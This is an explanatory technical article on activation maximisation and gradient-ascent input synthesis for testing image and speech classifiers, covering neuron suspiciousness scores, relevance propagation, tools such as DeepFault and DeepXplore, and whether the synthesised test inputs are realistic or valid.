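# Synthesising inputs that activate chosen neurons by gradient ascent, and judging whether such test inputs are realistic

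## What it means to build an input for a neuron

Activation maximisation is a technique for constructing an input, usually an image, that makes a chosen part of a trained neural network respond as strongly as possible. Researchers devised it in 2009 to find out what individual neurons had learned to detect. Software testers later adopted it to look for mistakes. They pick neurons they suspect of causing errors, build inputs that strongly activate those neurons, and check whether the network misclassifies them. The network often does misclassify these inputs, but it is much less clear whether they resemble anything it would receive in ordinary use. Their value as tests depends largely on that resemblance.

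### Neurons, layers and activations

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. For example, a network that classifies handwritten digits might take greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the format used in the standard MNIST collection. It receives each image as 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function to produce its activation.

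Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. The final layer of the digit network has ten neurons, one for each digit, and the network classifies the image as the digit whose neuron has the highest activation. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a network of this type with five layers of thirty neurons before the ten outputs. It has 27,420 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards but too many to inspect by hand.

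The fixed function at the end of each neuron is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It turns a total z into max(z, 0), so a positive total passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. Hashemifar and colleagues count a ReLU neuron as active whenever its output exceeds zero. Here, "activation" means the neuron's output, though some papers use it for the total before the function. While a neuron's total is well below zero, small changes to the image leave its output at exactly zero, so gradient ascent on the output has no slope to climb.

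### Two gradients

A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each number it depends on increases slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. It keeps the images fixed and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error. Activation maximisation instead uses the gradient with respect to the input, adjusting the pixels while the trained weights stay fixed.

For example, a neuron with two input pixels might have weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. If the pixels are 0.6 and 0.3, the total is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The slopes of the activation with respect to the pixels are the weights, 2 and −1, so brightening the first pixel or darkening the second raises the activation. Adding one tenth of each slope to its pixel changes the pixels to 0.8 and 0.2 and raises the activation to 0.9. Training would instead keep the pixels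 fixed and change the weights. The slopes it would use are the original pixel values, 0.6 and 0.3.

In deeper layers the slopes are no longer constant, because they depend on which neurons lower down are active for the current image, so the algorithm has to recompute them after every step. It does this with backpropagation, which is also used in training and works backwards from the chosen neuron to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain that at a ReLU the slope passes through unchanged if the neuron's total is positive and becomes zero otherwise.

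### The search and its limits

In the notation of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, activation maximisation is the problem

$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; a_i^l(\theta, \mathbf{x})$$

Here x is the input, θ stands for the frozen weights and biases, and a is the activation of neuron i in layer l. The solution x* is the input for which that activation is highest. Gradient ascent looks for it by repeating one small update:

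$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = \mathbf{x}_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a_i^l(\theta, \mathbf{x}_t)}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}$$

The experimenter picks the step size ε by trial and error. The loop stops after a set number of steps, or once the activation reaches a chosen level.

The formula also needs a limit on x, because the activation of the two-pixel neuron above would grow without bound if its first pixel did. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which introduced the technique, fixed the input's overall size (its norm) and rescaled the image to that size after each step. Testers more often force every pixel back into the range from 0 to 1.

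The loop finds a local maximum, an input where no small change increases the neuron's activation. A deep neuron's activation can have many local maxima, and the starting image determines which one gradient ascent reaches. The gradient at the current image doesn't show whether a much higher maximum exists elsewhere. Erhan and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by using nine different random images for each neuron. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, both for digits and for 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, the results no longer agreed. The researchers suspected that the method had worked so well at first because the data were simple, which is a reason not to rely on the earlier result for photographs.

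The formula also has no term for what images normally look like. Nguyen and colleagues started from random pixels and maximised the output neuron for "bell pepper" in a network trained on photographs. This produced fine-grained noise that the network classified as a bell pepper, but in which no person would recognise anything.

### From explaining neurons to testing networks

The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found one cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. Erhan and colleagues wanted to do the equivalent for artificial neurons. They varied the image itself, because searching existing images for the ones that excite a neuron most left them guessing which part of each image was responsible.

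Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Because people had labelled the training images, each output neuron stood for a known class, and the search could produce a picture of what the network had learned about "goose" or "ostrich". They maximised the raw score of the class rather than its probability, since a search can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others. In 2015 Google released DeepDream, which starts from an ordinary photograph and raises the activations of a whole layer at once. Its hallucinatory pictures made the technique famous outside the field.

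The choice of starting image matters for security, because a search that starts from a real photograph can produce a nearly identical image that the network classifies completely differently. Nguyen and colleagues recall the best-known case, in which a network labelled a picture of a school bus "ostrich" after changes so slight that it still looked like a school bus. Such inputs are called adversarial examples.

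Software testers already had "white-box" methods, which use knowledge of a program's internals to choose test cases, and tools such as DeepXplore (2017) had applied this approach to neural networks. In *DeepFault* (2019), Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen rated neurons as more suspicious the more their activity coincided with wrong classifications. They then used gradient ascent to alter correctly classified images to excite the most suspicious neurons. Hashemifar and colleagues extended the search to pathways, which are sets of neurons that run through successive layers, using what they call multi-stage gradient ascent.

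Synthesised inputs are used both to explain neurons and to test networks, but the two uses place different demands on the images. An image that could never exist can still help explain a neuron. If maximising "bell pepper" yields scraps of shiny green skin scattered over the frame, this suggests that the network relies on texture. But a tester who reports that the network fails on an image is making a claim about the network's quality, and scattered scraps of pepper are poor evidence for that claim. Activating a neuron strongly also does not show that it matters to the network. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) found in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that the inputs that activate a neuron most are not always those for which the network uses it most.

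### Why ordinary test data may not be enough

As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a dataset may not contain many of the images that would excite a given neuron, so a tester who runs the network on more real images may still miss them. MNIST has 10,000 test images, while the number of possible greyscale images with the same dimensions, at 256 shades per pixel, has nearly 1,900 digits. Almost all of those possible images are noise, but the legible ones still far outnumber any test set.

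Hashemifar and colleagues list neural Trojans among the ways a network can fail. A neural Trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network and that appears only under rare conditions. Ordinary test data will probably never meet those conditions, so a sabotaged network can still pass with a good score.

Suspicious neurons are a milder case. Their score comes from test data, so at least a few real images must have activated them. But those images differ from one another in many ways, and a neuron may be active on the hard ones without causing the network to fail on them. Building an input lets the tester control for some of these differences, because the original image and the altered one show the same digit in the same handwriting. If the classification changes once the suspicious neurons are more active, the tester has a better reason to look at those neurons. This doesn't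 prove that they cause the failures, since the altered pixels also affect many other neurons.

### Who decides the right answer?

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a test has passed or failed. For a program that sorts names, the oracle only has to check that the names come out in order. No one can write down a rule for exactly what makes an image a 4, which is why networks are trained to recognise handwritten digits. The correct labels in MNIST come from people instead. A newly synthesised input has no label, so a test that uses it has no oracle. This is known as the oracle problem.

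The network under test cannot supply the correct label for a synthesised input. In *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances*, Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019) ran activation maximisation from random noise on a network that recognises 35 spoken commands. The network assigned the intended command to 96.8% of the results, but a second network, trained separately to the same specification, agreed in only 7.6% of cases. Most of the successful inputs had no correct label, because listeners found the speech very unclear. When people heard a sample of them and rated it from 1 (completely unclear speech) to 5, the average rose above 1.5 for only one of the 35 commands.

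Testers usually avoid the problem by reusing an existing label. Hashemifar and colleagues start from a seed input, a real test image that the network classifies correctly, alter it, and count a failure if the classification changes. This takes little effort and needs no human judge, but it assumes that the seed's label still applies after the alteration. They also concede that a misclassification need not indicate a bug, because no trained network is right every time. One of their networks, for the CIFAR-10 set of small colour photographs, classifies only about 70% of ordinary test images correctly, so one more error from it is unsurprising.

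### Four questions about one altered image

Suppose the seed is a clearly written 4, and the search returns an altered image that the digit network classifies as a 9. Four things determine whether this counts against the network, and the testing literature often treats them as one.

An input is valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the domain's labels, here any digit from 0 to 9. If the search adds so much speckle to the 4 that nobody can make out a digit, the image is invalid, and "9" is no worse than any other output.

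An image is realistic if it looks like something that could have been recorded in the world. A 4 with a faint, perfectly regular grid of grey dots behind it is valid, since everyone reads it as a 4, but it is unrealistic because pen, paper and scanner would be unlikely to produce it. A rain-smeared postcode is realistic, but it may be invalid because nobody can read it.

Label preservation means that the seed's label is still correct for the generated input. Many people write a 4 with an open top, and if the search brightens the few pixels that close the gap, the result can be a valid, realistic 9. A network that classifies it as a 9 is correct, but a tester who has kept the label "4" will record a failure.

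An altered 4 that meets all these criteria may still be rare in the deployment distribution, which is the set of inputs a model receives in use, together with how often each occurs. If the failure depends on a flourish that appears on one envelope in ten million, the post office may reasonably ignore it, but the same failure on a common regional style of 4 would misdirect letters every day. Finding out how common a style is requires records of the mail that arrives, because the image alone doesn't show it.

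The safeguards that testers build into the search only partly address this. *DeepFault* limits how far each pixel may move from the original and constrains the permitted values, with the stated aim of keeping inputs realistic. A limit of a tenth of the brightness range, which Hashemifar and colleagues used when they ran *DeepFault* on MNIST, will usually leave a clear 4 recognisable as a 4, so it helps preserve the label. It does little for realism, because faint specks over the entire background stay within it. Keeping pixels between 0 and 1 does even less, since pure noise satisfies that rule. Hashemifar and colleagues list artificial inputs among the limitations of their own method, and leave to future work a check that the inputs are "realistic and representative of potential real-world scenarios". Realism and representativeness need separate checks, and the second is harder because it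 requires data about deployment, which a seed image and a set of weights do not contain.

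## Choosing which neurons and pathways to excite

The five-layer digit network described above has 150 hidden neurons (those between the pixels and the ten outputs), and there are over a quadrillion ways to choose ten of them. A tester therefore needs a rule for picking a target before building an input. The rule also affects how realistic the input can be. Some rules select neurons that real images have activated, while others select neurons that no test image has activated.

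### The hit spectrum

The rule in *DeepFault* comes from spectrum-based fault localisation, a technique for debugging ordinary software. A programmer runs many tests, records which lines of code each test executes, and first inspects the lines that ran mostly in failed tests. For a neural network, an active neuron takes the place of an executed line. The tester runs the network on labelled images and counts how often each hidden neuron was active and how often it was inactive, separately for right and wrong answers. These four counts are the neuron's hit spectrum. The oracle problem does not arise at this stage, because people have already labelled the images.

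A suspiciousness formula turns the four counts into one score. Let $a_f$ and $a_p$ be the numbers of failed and passed tests in which the neuron was active, and let $F$ and $P$ be the total numbers of failed and passed tests. Hashemifar and colleagues use three formulas:

$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{a_f/F}{a_f/F + a_p/P} \qquad \text{Ochiai} = \frac{a_f}{\sqrt{F\,(a_f + a_p)}} \qquad \text{Barinel} = 1 - \frac{a_p}{a_f + a_p}$$

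Barinel is the easiest to interpret, since it equals the network's error rate on the images that activate the neuron. Tarantula compares the share of failures in which the neuron was active with the share of passes in which it was active, and gives 0.5 when the two are equal. Ochiai is the geometric mean of the Barinel score and the share of failures in which the neuron was active, so it is high only when both are high.

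Suppose a network fails on 50 test images and passes on 950. Neuron A is active in most of the failures but also in many of the passes. Neuron B is rarely active, but the network fails on half of the images that activate it.

| Neuron | Active, failed | Active, passed | Inactive, failed | Inactive, passed | Tarantula | Ochiai | Barinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 190 | 10 | 760 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
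| B | 10 | 10 | 40 | 940 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

For A, the two rates are 40/50 = 0.8 and 190/950 = 0.2, so the Tarantula score is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80. Ochiai ranks A above B, while Tarantula and Barinel rank B above A.

Tarantula and Barinel agree here because they must. Let $r = a_p/a_f$, the number of passes per failure among the images that activate the neuron. Dividing the top and bottom of each formula by its numerator gives

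$$\text{Barinel} = \frac{1}{1 + r} \qquad \text{Tarantula} = \frac{1}{1 + (F/P)\,r}$$

Both scores fall as $r$ rises. If every neuron has the same $F$ and $P$, sorting by either score is the same as sorting by $r$, from lowest to highest. A has an $r$ of 4.75 and B has an $r$ of 1, so B comes first under both. When Hashemifar and colleagues ran *DeepFault* with the two formulas, the results were identical for every network and every number of neurons. Agreement that follows from algebra is no evidence that the formulas find the same critical regions of a network, though Hashemifar and colleagues take similar results from different formulas as a sign of this.

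Tarantula and Barinel give a perfect score of 1 to a neuron that was active in a single failed test and no passed test, though the evidence is one image. Ochiai would give it only 0.14 in this example. The original *DeepFault* experiments used a formula called D* instead of Barinel. D* divides the cube of $a_f$ by the sum of $a_p$ and the number of failures in which the neuron was inactive, and it favours A over B even more strongly than Ochiai does, by 320 to 20. A tester who wants to account for most of the network's errors has reason to choose A, because B can be involved in at most ten of the fifty.

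### From active neurons to relevant ones

The hit spectrum records whether a neuron was active but not whether its activity affected the network's output. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can't affect the output, yet it can still get the highest possible score. Hashemifar and colleagues reduce this problem by first estimating how much each neuron contributed to the network's decision, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the raw score of the predicted class and divides it among the neurons one layer at a time, back to the pixels.

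The redistribution rule is

$$R_j^{(l)} = \sum_k \frac{x_j\, w_{jk}}{\sum_i x_i\, w_{ik}}\, R_k^{(l+1)}$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in layer $l$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer, and $R$ is relevance. Neuron $j$ adds $x_j w_{jk}$ to neuron $k$'s total, so the fraction is $j$'s share of that total, and $j$ receives the same share of $k$'s relevance. Because the shares add up to one, the relevance in each layer adds up to the original output score.

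For example, four neurons with activations of 2, 3, 1 and 1 might feed the winning output through weights of 3, 1, 2 and −1. Their contributions, which are also their relevances, are 6, 3, 2 and −1, so the output score is 10. The second neuron is the most active, but the first has twice its relevance. The first neuron then passes its relevance of 6 down. If two neurons in the layer below supplied 0.5 and 1.5 of its total activation of 2, they receive 1.5 and 4.5 from it, plus any relevance from other neurons above.

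The critical neurons in a layer are the smallest set whose combined relevance exceeds a fraction α of the output score. Hashemifar and colleagues set α to 0.7, so the threshold in the example is 7. The first neuron has a relevance of only 6, but the first two total 9, so those two are critical. On a misclassified image, LRP starts from the wrong class that the network chose, so the critical neurons are those that most supported the error.

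Hashemifar and colleagues took this definition from *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022). To test whether critical neurons matter, Xie, Li and colleagues set the outputs of each training image's critical neurons to zero and checked whether the classification changed. In their MNIST network, with α at 0.7, the critical neurons made up 9.3% of a layer on average. Switching them off changed 89.3% of the classifications, while switching off all the others changed only 9.6%. This is good evidence that the critical neurons, taken together, support the decision. In a network for ten classes of ImageNet photographs, however, 41% of each layer was critical at the same α, too large a share to be a narrow route through the network.

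### Joining neurons into a pathway

After identifying the critical neurons for each image, Hashemifar and colleagues compile hit spectra and compute suspiciousness scores. They then select the *k* highest-scoring neurons in every layer and treat them together as a suspicious pathway. *DeepFault* instead selects the top *k* across all hidden layers combined and breaks ties in favour of deeper layers, so its targets may all be in one or two layers. For the MNIST networks, Hashemifar and colleagues tried *k* = 1, 5 and 10. Their narrowest network has twenty neurons per layer, so *k* = 10 selects half of each layer.

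The published pseudocode should count passes only for critical neurons, but it sends correctly classified images on which a neuron is not critical to the branch for failures. A neuron that was active on every image and critical on none would then score 1, the maximum, under both Ochiai and Barinel. Different neurons would also have different totals, so Tarantula and Barinel would no longer have to agree, and their figures do differ in the published results for pathways. The pseudocode contains other slips, so the code used in the experiments may differ from it.

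The selected neurons may not form a causal pathway. In a fully connected network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so a connection between two selected neurons is little evidence that one excites the other. Its weight could be close to zero, or it could be negative, in which case exciting the earlier neuron would suppress the later one. Five neurons in each of five layers also give 3,125 possible paths through one neuron per layer, and the scores do not show which of these paths carried an error.

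The selected neurons may never have been active on the same image. Suppose that 25 of the 50 failures are 4s that the network classified as 9s, and the other 25 are 7s that it classified as 1s. One neuron in the second layer is active only in the first 25 failures and five passes, and one in the third layer is active only in the other 25 failures and five different passes. Both neurons score 0.99 under Tarantula, 0.65 under Ochiai and 0.83 under Barinel, higher than A and B on every formula. Selecting the top neurons in each layer would therefore put both in one pathway, although no test image activated both.

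LRP follows the connections, but only for one image at a time. Adding up the counts over all the images discards which neurons were critical together. A tester could recover this information by checking how many real images activate the whole pathway. If none do, the search targets a combination of activations that the available data never produced, and there is less reason to expect a realistic result. Xie and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether one neuron acts through another, because it switched off critical neurons in all layers at once.

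### Targets chosen for coverage

Other testers choose targets that their existing tests have missed. In ordinary software, coverage is the share of the code that the tests have executed. For a network, it might be the share of neurons that at least one test has activated. *DeepXplore* picks its targets at random from the neurons that no test has activated. Researchers disagree about whether tests with higher neuron coverage find more faults.

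Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, divide a neuron's activity more finely. They record the lowest and highest activations that the training data produce in each neuron and split this range into equal sections, each of which a test suite should reach. They call anything outside the range the corner-case region. A tester can aim for that region, but no training image produced an activation there. The resulting image could be unusual but realistic, though aiming for the region doesn't ensure this.

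Individual connections can also be targets. In *DeepCon*, Zhou, Dou and colleagues define a connection's contribution as its weight multiplied by the activation of the neuron it leaves, the same product that appears in the LRP rule. In their example, two neurons with activations of 0.4 and 0.2 feed the same output through weights of 0.5 and 1.3. A test that counts activations above 0.25 would include only the first neuron, although the second contributes more (0.26 against 0.20).

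Zhou and colleagues find the active contributions for an image by working backwards from the winning output. They rescale the contributions to that output to run from 0 to 1, keep the connections with the largest ones, and repeat this for the neurons at the other end of those connections, layer by layer. Every neuron they keep is therefore linked to the output through strong contributions on the same image, which selecting the top *k* neurons in each layer does not guarantee. Their search uses gradient ascent to activate contributions that were inactive on all the test images. On average across five networks, 62.6% of the inputs it produced caused misclassifications, ranging from 11% for one small digit network to nearly 100% for a large photograph classifier.

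Neuron path coverage (NPC), from Xie and colleagues, measures coverage over sets of critical neurons. It groups the training images of each class by their critical neurons, then merges the critical neurons of each group into one typical path. For a new image, it calculates how much the critical neurons in each layer overlap with those of each typical path for the class that the network chose. A small overlap means that the network classified the image using mostly different critical neurons from those in that typical path. NPC divides the range of possible overlaps into 200 intervals, and coverage is the share of intervals that a test suite reaches. A second version compares activation values along the path instead. Xie and colleagues use NPC to judge existing test suites, but an unreached interval could also serve as a target.

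All these rules stay fixed while the test runs. *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) found that fixed rules perform inconsistently. On two small digit-recognition networks, every existing rule tested did worse than random selection at increasing one common measure of coverage. The paper's tool, Adapt, learns a rule during testing. It describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as whether the neuron lies in the last quarter of the layers or has never been active, and gives each feature a weight. It excites the ten neurons with the highest weighted totals, records the coverage gained, and builds new sets of weights by mixing the most successful sets and adding a little random noise. The learned rules favoured neurons in the last quarter of the layers on three of the four networks, but avoided them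 on the fourth.

Lee and colleagues also found that targeting three neurons had little effect on the image, while targeting thirty often produced a result too far from the original. The number of failures can be misleading. On one digit network, a fixed rule produced an average of 1,080 misclassified inputs per starting image, more than Adapt's 956. But all of the fixed rule's failures came from one of the twenty starting images and received the same wrong label, while Adapt found failures from sixteen.

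### Correlation with failure and its causes

A suspiciousness score measures how closely a neuron's activity is associated with the network's errors. *DeepFault* (Eniser et al.) describes the score in terms of correlation but concludes that suspicious neurons are partly responsible for poor performance, which does not follow from the score. For example, a neuron that detects faint pen strokes may simply be active on digits that are hard to read, and retraining it would not fix an error that arises elsewhere in the network. Using LRP to select critical neurons rules out those with no influence on the output, but it does not show that the network would have been right if a critical neuron had behaved differently.

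An error on an input synthesised to excite a suspicious neuron may not prove that the neuron is at fault. In Lee and colleagues' random baseline, a search that excited randomly chosen neurons, given ten minutes per image, found misclassified inputs from 17 of 20 digit images on each of two networks. Errors therefore count as evidence against suspicious neurons only if exciting them produces clearly more errors than exciting the same number of random neurons, with the same limit on changes to the image.

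A more direct test is to change the neuron itself and leave the image alone. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) describes a method called CARE, which fixes a hidden neuron at a chosen value, lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and measures the average effect on the unwanted behaviour. For neuron A, a tester could set its activation to zero in the 40 failures where it was active. If many of the classifications became correct, A would be contributing to those errors. If none changed, its activity alone would not explain them. CARE needs a separate calculation for each neuron, and Hashemifar and colleagues cite the amount of computation required as a drawback of such methods. They also acknowledge that causal methods help to explain problems that their own approach only locates.

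Vares and Johnson (2025), in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, make a similar objection to methods for repairing networks. They argue that a wrong prediction usually comes from a combination of the network's structure, its input and interactions among its neurons, so fixes that rely on correlations often fail to generalise. Their paper is a review with no new experiments, and they point out that the field has no standard benchmark for comparing causal repairs.

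For ordinary software, researchers can check the scores against known faults. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) reports that Ochiai's success depended on how the most suspicious statements were connected in the program. Ochiai ranked the faulty statement first in 49% of 1,720 cases when it belonged to the largest connected group of these statements, but in only 3% of 164 cases when it belonged to a smaller group. The best single predictor of success was how many statements had the same score as the faulty one, and using the program's structure to break these ties raised the share of correct first choices by only one percentage point. Neurons with the same hit spectrum also tie, and a network may have no single faulty neuron to find.

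## Gradient ascent on one neuron or a set of neurons

Once a tester has a target and has chosen a starting image, gradient ascent builds the input in a loop. The program computes the gradient, takes a step, forces the pixels back into the permitted range, and then either repeats or stops. Every stage, from the starting image to the stopping point, involves a choice that affects how natural the result looks.

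### Choosing a start

The search can start from random noise, a blank image or a seed input. Noise suits the study of single neurons because the experimenter can compare the results of several starts, as Erhan and colleagues did. But noise activates little of a trained network. In *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2019) looked for a small set of images that would let buyers of a trained network detect tampering with its weights and biases. They measured how many of these parameters affected the output for different kinds of image. In their CIFAR-10 network, 36% affected the output for an average training image, but only 12% for an average noise image. A target neuron is therefore more likely to be inactive when the search starts from noise than from a training image. Some of the noise also remains in the result, because pixels with little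 effect on the target barely change.

When gradient ascent starts from a blank image, everything in the final image comes from the search. Luo and colleagues generated new test images this way, setting every pixel to zero and then changing the image over a fixed number of steps. But a blank start gives the same result every time for the same target, so it can't show whether other maxima exist.

Neither start steers the search towards a recognisable digit or photograph. Testers usually prefer to start from a seed input, which is already realistic and labelled, but the search then covers only inputs close to the seeds. If none of the seeds is a 4 in a particular regional style, small changes to them are unlikely to produce one.

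### When the gradient is zero

The two-pixel neuron from the first section shows how a search can stall. Its activation is

$$a = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$$

Suppose the pixels are 0.2 and 0.3. The total is 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the activation is zero. Brightening the first pixel to 0.21 raises the total to −0.38, but the activation is still zero. Both slopes are therefore zero, so gradient ascent doesn't change the pixels, even with a larger step size.

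The usual remedy is to climb the total before the ReLU, which still has slopes of 2 and −1. With a step size of 0.1, the search then proceeds as follows:

| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The fourth step would take the second pixel to −0.1, so the program clips it to 0. Further steps change nothing, because both pixels are now at their limits.

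This remedy works only if the gradient can pass from the target back to the pixels. If every neuron that feeds the target has a total well below zero, the target's total has no slope either. Some networks avoid dead zones with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small number such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. The slopes at the starting point would then be 0.02 and −0.01. The search would move, but would need 80 steps of the same size to bring the total to zero.

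The end point, (1, 0), is a corner of the permitted range, which explains why unconstrained results look so harsh. A first-layer neuron's total is a weighted sum of the pixels, so it is highest when every pixel with a positive weight is white and every pixel with a negative weight is black. A deeper ReLU neuron's total is also a weighted sum of the pixels as long as no neuron below it switches on or off. Until one does, the search keeps pushing each pixel in the same direction, because nothing in the objective favours moderate values.

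### Steps, limits and stopping

A small step size wastes computation, while a large one can make the search jump back and forth across a peak. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) timed how long their test generator took to find a first failure at different step sizes. For ImageNet networks, it took 9.3 seconds with a step size of 0.01, about one second with 10, and 6.7 seconds with 100. For MNIST networks, the smallest step size was the fastest, and for networks that steer cars, step size made almost no difference. Testers therefore have to tune the step size for each network. Too large a step can also make the image less realistic by changing it far more than is needed to cause the failure.

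A limit on the distance from the seed can make the target unreachable. If each pixel in the example may change by at most 0.1, the best point is (0.3, 0.2), where the total is −0.1 and the neuron is still inactive. The tester then has to accept a larger change or try another seed.

Stopping after a fixed number of steps makes different targets easier to compare. A tester looking for failures can instead stop as soon as the network's prediction changes. This keeps the alteration small, but the resulting images lie just across the border between two classes, and some may be ambiguous to people too.

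### Neurons that pull in opposite directions

The simplest way to activate several neurons at once is to average their gradients and step along the average, but the gradients can cancel, leaving no direction to step in. Suppose a second neuron has the activation max(0, −2$x_1$ + $x_2$ + 1). At (0.4, 0.2), both neurons are active, the first at 0.1 and the second at 0.4. Their gradients are (2, −1) and (−2, 1), which average to (0, 0). Wherever both neurons are active, any change that raises one activation lowers the other by the same amount, so their sum stays at 0.5.

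Partial conflicts are harder to notice because the average activation still rises. If the second neuron's slopes were (−1, 0) instead, the average gradient would be (0.5, −0.5). A small step in that direction raises the first neuron's activation but lowers the second's, because the first neuron has the longer gradient. With two neurons, rescaling both gradients to the same length before averaging prevents this, at least for small steps that no pixel limit cuts short. With three or more, one neuron's activation can still fall. A high average activation therefore doesn't guarantee that every target neuron is active.

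### DeepFault

For each correctly classified test image, *DeepFault* (2019) computes the gradient of every suspicious neuron. At each pixel, it takes the plain average of these gradients, multiplies it by a step parameter, and caps the result at the maximum distance. It then adds the result to the pixel and clips the new value to the permitted range. The algorithm as published does this once per image, whereas ordinary gradient ascent repeats the step. The step parameter was 1 for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10, and no pixel could change by more than 10% of its range.

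The experiments used three fully connected MNIST networks and three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, all with leaky ReLUs. For each suspiciousness formula, the researchers synthesised 100 images per setting, ten from each class, and measured how many the network still classified correctly. As a control, they synthesised 500 images in five runs to excite the same number of randomly chosen neurons, spread similarly over the layers.

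On MNIST, targeting suspicious neurons lowered accuracy more than targeting random ones. When the search targeted ten neurons in the network with eight hidden layers, accuracy was 13% with suspicious neurons, whichever of the three formulas selected them, and 87% with random neurons. The size of the changes doesn't explain this gap, because the searches that targeted random neurons altered the images almost as much.

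The CIFAR-10 results were mixed. In the first network, exciting ten neurons chosen by Tarantula or Ochiai reduced accuracy to 20% or less, compared with 79% for random neurons. Exciting neurons chosen by D\* left accuracy at 90%, so it did less harm than exciting random ones. In the third network, accuracy was 88% with Ochiai's neurons, barely different from the 91% with random ones. Tarantula did best overall, but its searches changed the images about a third more than the random searches did, which may account for part of its lead.

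The extra damage that *DeepFault* treats as evidence of badly trained weights could more simply come from healthy neurons that detect another class. The researchers computed suspiciousness separately for each class. Among images of a 4, the failures include those that the network misclassified as a 9, so a neuron that correctly responds to 9-like shapes will look suspicious. Exciting that neuron on a clear 4 pushes the network towards "9", even if the neuron works correctly. The random control shows that the formulas find neurons that influence errors, but it can't distinguish faulty neurons from healthy detectors of another class.

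The researchers also measured how many of the targeted neurons increased in activation. On MNIST, 97% to 99% did when there were up to five targets, and 91% did when there were ten. On CIFAR-10, with ten to fifty targets, 88% to 92% did. These figures are averages, and the results for D\* on CIFAR-10 were lower, at 65% to 81%. The researchers say that conflicting gradients may prevent a search from increasing every target's activation.

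A rise is also a weaker result than activation. With a leaky ReLU, a neuron whose total goes from −0.4 to −0.1 counts as a success although it never becomes positive. The search also raised neurons it wasn't targeting. When it targeted only the most suspicious neuron in the MNIST networks, between 78% and 90% of the ten most suspicious neurons rose as well, depending on the formula, which makes a failure on such an image hard to attribute to one neuron.

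### Small changes that add up

*DeepFault* describes its images as highly adversarial, although its algorithm only increases the activations of hidden neurons and never tries to change the classification. The classification changes because those neurons feed into the output, and because very small changes to many pixels can have a large combined effect.

A neuron might receive all 784 pixels of an MNIST image through weights of 0.05 or −0.05. Gradient ascent can brighten each pixel with a positive weight by 0.1, a tenth of the brightness range, and darken each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. If no pixel hits its limit, each change adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the neuron's total, and together they add 3.92. The pixel changes are small enough that a person would still read the same digit. But adding 3.92 to a hidden neuron's total can easily change the network's output, and if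 it does, the image is an adversarial example.

The distances in *DeepFault* suggest that its MNIST images changed in much this way. In an average image with one target neuron, the sizes of the pixel changes added up to 41.4. The straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, was 2.0. If 414 pixels each moved by 0.1, the two figures would be 41.4 and 2.03. A mixture of large and small changes with the same total and the same limit would give a noticeably lower second figure. So roughly half the pixels in a typical image must have moved by close to the maximum, which contradicts the paper's remark that the distance limit rarely had any effect. The result is probably a faint, fairly even speckle, since pen strokes rarely cover half the image.

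The evaluation measures realism by closeness to the seed, which is a poor guide to how likely an image is in the field. Suppose a faulty camera randomly moves each of the 784 pixels up or down by 0.1, with equal probability. The changes mostly cancel out, and the neuron's total typically moves by about 0.14 (0.005 times the square root of 784). Gradient ascent moves it 28 times as far with changes of the same size. The two images are equally close to the seed, but the camera will effectively never produce the second, because all 784 random changes would have to go in the right direction at once.

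Requiring closeness also excludes common changes. If someone writes a 4 slightly further to the left, many pixels switch between black and white, which puts the new image far outside a limit of 0.1 per pixel. A tester who wants to know how a network handles ordinary handwriting therefore needs to allow other kinds of change.

### DeepXplore

DeepXplore predates *DeepFault* by two years and handles both labels and realism differently. Pei and colleagues run several networks that do the same task and look for an image on which they disagree, rather than relying on the seed's label. If the image has a single correct answer, at least one network must be wrong. The method needs no human labels, so it partly solves the oracle problem.

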